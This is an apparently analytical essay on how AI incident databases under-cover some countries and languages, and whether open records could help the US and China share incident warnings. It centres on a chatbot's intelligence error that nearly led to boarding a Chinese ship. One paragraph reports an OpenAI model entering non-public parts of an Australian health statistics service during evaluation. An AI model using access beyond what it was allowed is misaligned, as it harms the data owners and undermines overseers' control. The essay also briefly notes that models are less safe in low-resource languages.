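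Judging coverage by population can also make it look better than it is. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, who work in Ljubljana and helped to build AIM, described it as it stood in August 2024 in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (2024). Two of its 12,883 records were tagged "Slovenia", and one of those was about Microsoft's carbon emissions. AIM had linked it to Slovenia because an article remarked that the company used more electricity than the whole country. Slovenia has about 0.03% of the world's people, so its proportional share would be three or four records. The two tagged records come close to that, but at most one described something that had happened in Slovenia.

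The harm rate probably also varies from place to place. Iradukunda cites research showing that models are less safe in languages with little training data, and are more likely, for example, to give advice on bombs or fraud. Many African languages have little training data. The harm rate may therefore be highest in some of the languages from which the databases collect least, though total incident counts could hide this if few people use the models in those languages.

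Press coverage varies even among countries with large English-language media. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa prioritized different AI risks. Left- and right-leaning American outlets differed too. If a database contains few South African cases of some harm, that may be because South African editors give it less priority.

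Changes in exposure can also make trends in incident counts misleading. From OpenAI's figures and other public sources, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones, so the number of harmful conversations rose while their share fell from 60% to 33%. Individual cases in the AIID rose from two to six, which on its own would suggest that chatbots were getting more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they assume that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers' own model gave a weight of only about 59% to the conclusion that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell.

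### Measuring the gap

The OECD already calculates incidents as a share of AI news events for AIM as a whole, and it has the data to do the same for each country. This would show whether African countries have few incident records because Event Registry supplies little AI news about them or because AIM's models classify a smaller share of that news as incidents. It would not reveal harm that the press did not report.

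Epidemiologists often estimate missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AIID had 60 incidents from a region, AIM had 150 once duplicates were removed, and 30 appeared in both. AIM would have found half of the AIID's cases. If it also found half of all cases, the true total would be 300. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but the AIID and AIM share many sources, which makes their overlap too large and the estimate too low. Harm that no outlet reports can't appear on either list, so the method would estimate how many reported incidents the databases miss but leave out the unreported harm that Iradukunda is most worried about.

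### How the gaps pass into research

Researchers who reuse the records inherit these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends rather than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database records 2% of harms in both years, and harms double from 1,000 to 2,000, its records also double, from 20 to 40. But if harms stay at 1,000 and the recorded share rises to 4%, perhaps because an editor has started reading regional fact-checkers, the records still double.

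The databases' biases have changed over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attributed a dip in the AIID's 2022 intake to limits on data collection rather than a fall in incidents. AIM changed its method in November 2024 and may have added languages then. In the OECD's February 2026 study of trends, a theme's share of coverage could have grown simply because AIM had started including the press of countries where the theme was already prominent.

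Gaps in coverage can also mislead studies of how societies respond to AI harm. Richards and colleagues built their main case study on fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school. The AIID had 21 reports tagged as responses to that incident, so they could follow what the parents, the school, the police and lawmakers did almost step by step. The AIID also has a similar case from Almendralejo, in Spain. A researcher who relies on English-language reports will usually learn less about what Spanish parents and officials did, and could mistake thin documentation for a weak response. Richards and colleagues avoid claims about all AI incidents for this sort of reason.

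The method that Mengesha and colleagues propose guards against treating missing data as an absence of harm by telling analysts to abstain when the evidence is too poor, but it cannot supply the evidence. The team could estimate American exposure because surveys, web-traffic figures and OpenAI's disclosures happened to exist. An analyst asking the same question about Nigeria or Bangladesh might well have to answer "unclassifiable".

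## Can open records inform states that do not trust each other?

Rival governments have little reason to tell each other about their own AI failures, or to believe what they are told. Public databases might help, because officials in Beijing or Washington can read them without asking the other side for anything. This argument is reconstructed from related proposals, most of which were for something else, such as a hotline or a reporting standard.

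### The case for open records

The AIID links every incident to the reports behind it. A Chinese official who distrusts the American government can read those reports, see who their sources were and compare their claims with what China's own agencies know, instead of relying on an American official's word.

Open records also need no treaty, and a diplomatic quarrel would not interrupt the AIID's weekly download. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American officials fear China will ask for concessions in return for joining a bilateral mechanism, as it has before. Such mechanisms can also fail when relations worsen. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. China left a military telephone link unused during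 Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan.

Finally, two governments could use the definitions and standard fields from public records in their own messages without revealing secrets. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren put shared definitions first among the tasks of the standing dialogue they propose.

### What Beijing could learn from incident 1701

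*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) retells CNN's account of an intelligence error in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. To find out what a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. The report said the cargo included components for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials rechecked the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the material and called off the operation.

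CNN published the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report had "almost started a war". The AIID lists it as incident 1701. Because nobody boarded the ship, the AIID counts it as a near harm, and the OECD would probably call it a hazard.

If Chinese planners had noticed the American preparations at the time, they might well have taken them for a deliberate provocation. According to the public account, the cause was a chatbot's error that passed into a finished intelligence report and almost into a military operation. That gives Chinese planners a reason, in a future confrontation, to ask what the Americans think they know before responding.

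But the information came between three and six months late. The AIID dates the incident to 18 September, the day of CNN's story, so anyone sorting the records by date would place it months too late. Almost all of the delay came before CNN published, so faster editing would hardly have helped.

China did not need the AIID to find out either. By mid-morning on 19 September in Beijing, hours after CNN's story, the Chinese newspaper Global Times had published a detailed account, *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026). Both this article and Feng's, which appeared in the newspaper's English edition a day later, cite CNN and do not mention the database. The AIID's record contains a single report and a summary of it. Beijing would have learned nothing new from the record in September, though its permanent number and its place beside other chatbot failures may help a researcher in five years' time.

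Much is also missing from the public account. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's story also did not identify the ship. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though people familiar with such systems said it was probably a rebranded commercial model. The AIID therefore lists the developer only as "chatbot developers".

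These gaps limit what China can do with the record. Chinese officials could compare the story with the ship's log if they had the ship's name and a date. Chinese engineers could test whether their own military's chatbots make the same mistake if they knew the model's name and the analyst's instructions. Without these details, the record gives them only a true but very general warning about chatbots and intelligence work.

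### Whom the reader has to trust

A sceptical reader who traces incident 1701 back to its source finds four people whom CNN has not named. She has to trust CNN instead of the American government. In this case she has some reason to, since an American broadcaster gains little by inventing a story that embarrasses the American military.

A state may be less willing to trust records that accuse it. The AI Incident Database's *Government of China* page lists that government as a harmed party in incident 1701 and as a deployer in three others. One of the three, incident 1055, is based on an FBI official's statement that adversaries, particularly ones affiliated with China, were using AI in cyberattacks. Another concerns a fake video of the Philippine president that a China-linked network allegedly spread. The Chinese government is likely to see the FBI record as an American accusation, even if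 the editors qualify it with "reportedly".

The OECD's monitor has the same problem. OECD's *Chinese AI-Enabled Research Vessel Conducts Surveillance Near Taiwan* (2026) describes the *Tongji*, a ship that Taiwanese authorities were monitoring and suspected of helping the Chinese navy. Despite the OECD's usual disclaimer, a Chinese official would see Taiwan's suspicions under the name of an organisation that China does not belong to, in a summary written by an American company's language model.

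The AIID is American, but its record of incident 1701 lists the US Department of Defense as a deployer and the Chinese crew among those harmed. This is decent evidence that its editors do not simply protect their own government.

A bigger difficulty is that open records reveal more about some countries than others. Chinese officials could read about the analyst's mistake because American insiders talked to a reporter and CNN was free to publish. If an analyst in the Chinese military made the same mistake, American officials would be much less likely to read about it in a Chinese newspaper. China may therefore learn more from open records about American military failures than the United States learns about Chinese ones, and American officials might reasonably conclude that openness does them more harm than good.

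A distrustful reader also has to consider deliberate manipulation. Both databases rely heavily on the press, and AIM adds records without human review. A government that wanted to make a rival's AI look dangerous could plant stories and let other outlets repeat them. This would be harder with the AIID, where an editor checks each submission, but an editor can't investigate a claim about a secret military system.

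### What companies and governments keep back

Most of the detail missing from incident 1701 probably exists in someone's files. The AIID's founders had hoped that companies and governments would add such files to a network of shared databases. Eight years later, this has not happened as they had hoped, and McGregor (2026) tries to explain why in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*.

His explanation for companies is legal liability. A plaintiff suing for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident report describes one in writing. A court can order the company to hand over the report. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. A company lawyer who watched that trial would be wary of letting engineers write candid accounts of how their product harmed someone. Many companies still collect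 complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Governments have coordinated data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Collecting data on harms is politically harder because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, which gives them reason to resist. McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, where agreement is easier, and label them as security incidents so that nobody mistakes them for a full record of harm. He also points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, which would define the competing terms and open a path to federal incident reporting.

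He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This might well make products safer, but a foreign government would see none of it. Liability also doesn't explain why the Pentagon kept quiet about the Chinese ship. A full account would have revealed that American intelligence could obtain the ship's manifest, and perhaps how.

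The new reporting laws do not make these files public either. Authorities that receive incident reports under the EU's AI Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in them. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary containing only anonymised and aggregated information. There is a good reason for these rules, since companies are more likely to be frank when they know a report will stay private. But the best evidence will therefore go to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, and a reader in Beijing will still have to rely on the press.

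### The direct channel

The United States and China have meanwhile agreed to warn each other directly. On 20 September 2026, two days after CNN's story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he left chip export controls out of the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the latest round of trade negotiations had included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

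Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. In the White House's version, the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version has "AI incidents", as does the list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither government's quoted passage defines an incident. The two versions also differ slightly on the dialogue that accompanies the channel. The American text describes it as already established, with the next exchange "by" November, while in the Chinese text the countries agree to establish it and hold the exchange "in" November.

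Progress since then has been hard to see. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after a warning.

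The missing threshold matters because, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. The OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026 did so during internal training and evaluation, and Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, the ministry's security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company and might have had only hours to judge whether someone had ordered it. A direct warning could have reached them in time, unlike a database record, but it would have helped only if they believed it.

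Open records could help governments that distrust each other share warnings about AI incidents. If the United States warned China about an incident, and journalists or a court later established what the model had done, Chinese officials could compare the warning with the public account. A government that expects the facts to become public has more reason to be truthful, and a few warnings confirmed this way would make the next one easier to believe. This works only for incidents that eventually become public, and the government giving the warning cannot always predict which ones will.

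### What the IAPS proposal would borrow

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published their plan for a channel before the September agreement. They want the channel to be voluntary, limited to technical facts and run by civilian agencies. The US State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests leading companies' models before release. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would use the channel routinely, so that they would already know each other in an emergency. The existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

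Elmgren and Koh define an incident much more narrowly than the public databases do. In their definition, an AI system has to malfunction, be compromised or misused, or behave unexpectedly, and endanger life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems such as a gradual decline in performance. They also exclude intelligence exchange and disputes over who was responsible for an attack.

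Their channel would therefore probably not have carried a report of incident 1701. Once officials had called off the boarding, no large-scale response was necessary, and an honest message would have involved secret intelligence. China learned of the event only because insiders spoke to the press. Public reporting, even if late and incomplete, may be the only way other states learn of embarrassing near misses like this one.

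Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two governments draw on the AIID, the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for the plan's notification template. A Chinese official filling in such a template would describe the system, the event and the harm under headings that an American counterpart already understood. Both governments would have to accept some of the databases' categories, but not their records.

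Some of those categories have already spread. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident and lists the AIID among its sources. McGregor says the framework led to work on incident standards at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). He has an obvious interest in the AIID's influence, but his account is plausible. The ISO work could matter most here because China is a member of ISO, and Chinese officials are more likely to use terms they helped write than terms from the OECD.

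Organizations can use the same headings and mean different things by them. The AIID and the OECD still disagree about whether a near miss is an incident, and the White House and the State Council used different names for the technology. McGregor also warns that security specialists and product-safety specialists want different things from an incident report. A report of a stolen model needs different fields from a report of a chatbot that encourages suicide, and the first is much more useful in a channel for urgent warnings.

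It is also unclear how much information either government would have available to send. Elmgren and Koh consider domestic incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, which suggests that its officials take the category seriously. But inclusion in an emergency plan does not amount to a public register, and they mention no Chinese database among the sources for their template. The Global Times articles show that Chinese journalists found the story without the AIID, but not whether Chinese officials or researchers use it.

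Public cases could help the two governments agree on a threshold for warnings before an emergency. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, similarly thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Comparing old incidents from the databases would fit both descriptions. Each side could take the same twenty records, mark the ones it would expect a warning about, and compare answers. If American officials left out incident 1701 and Chinese officials put it at the top of their list, both would learn that they disagree about when to use the channel, which the September texts leave open.
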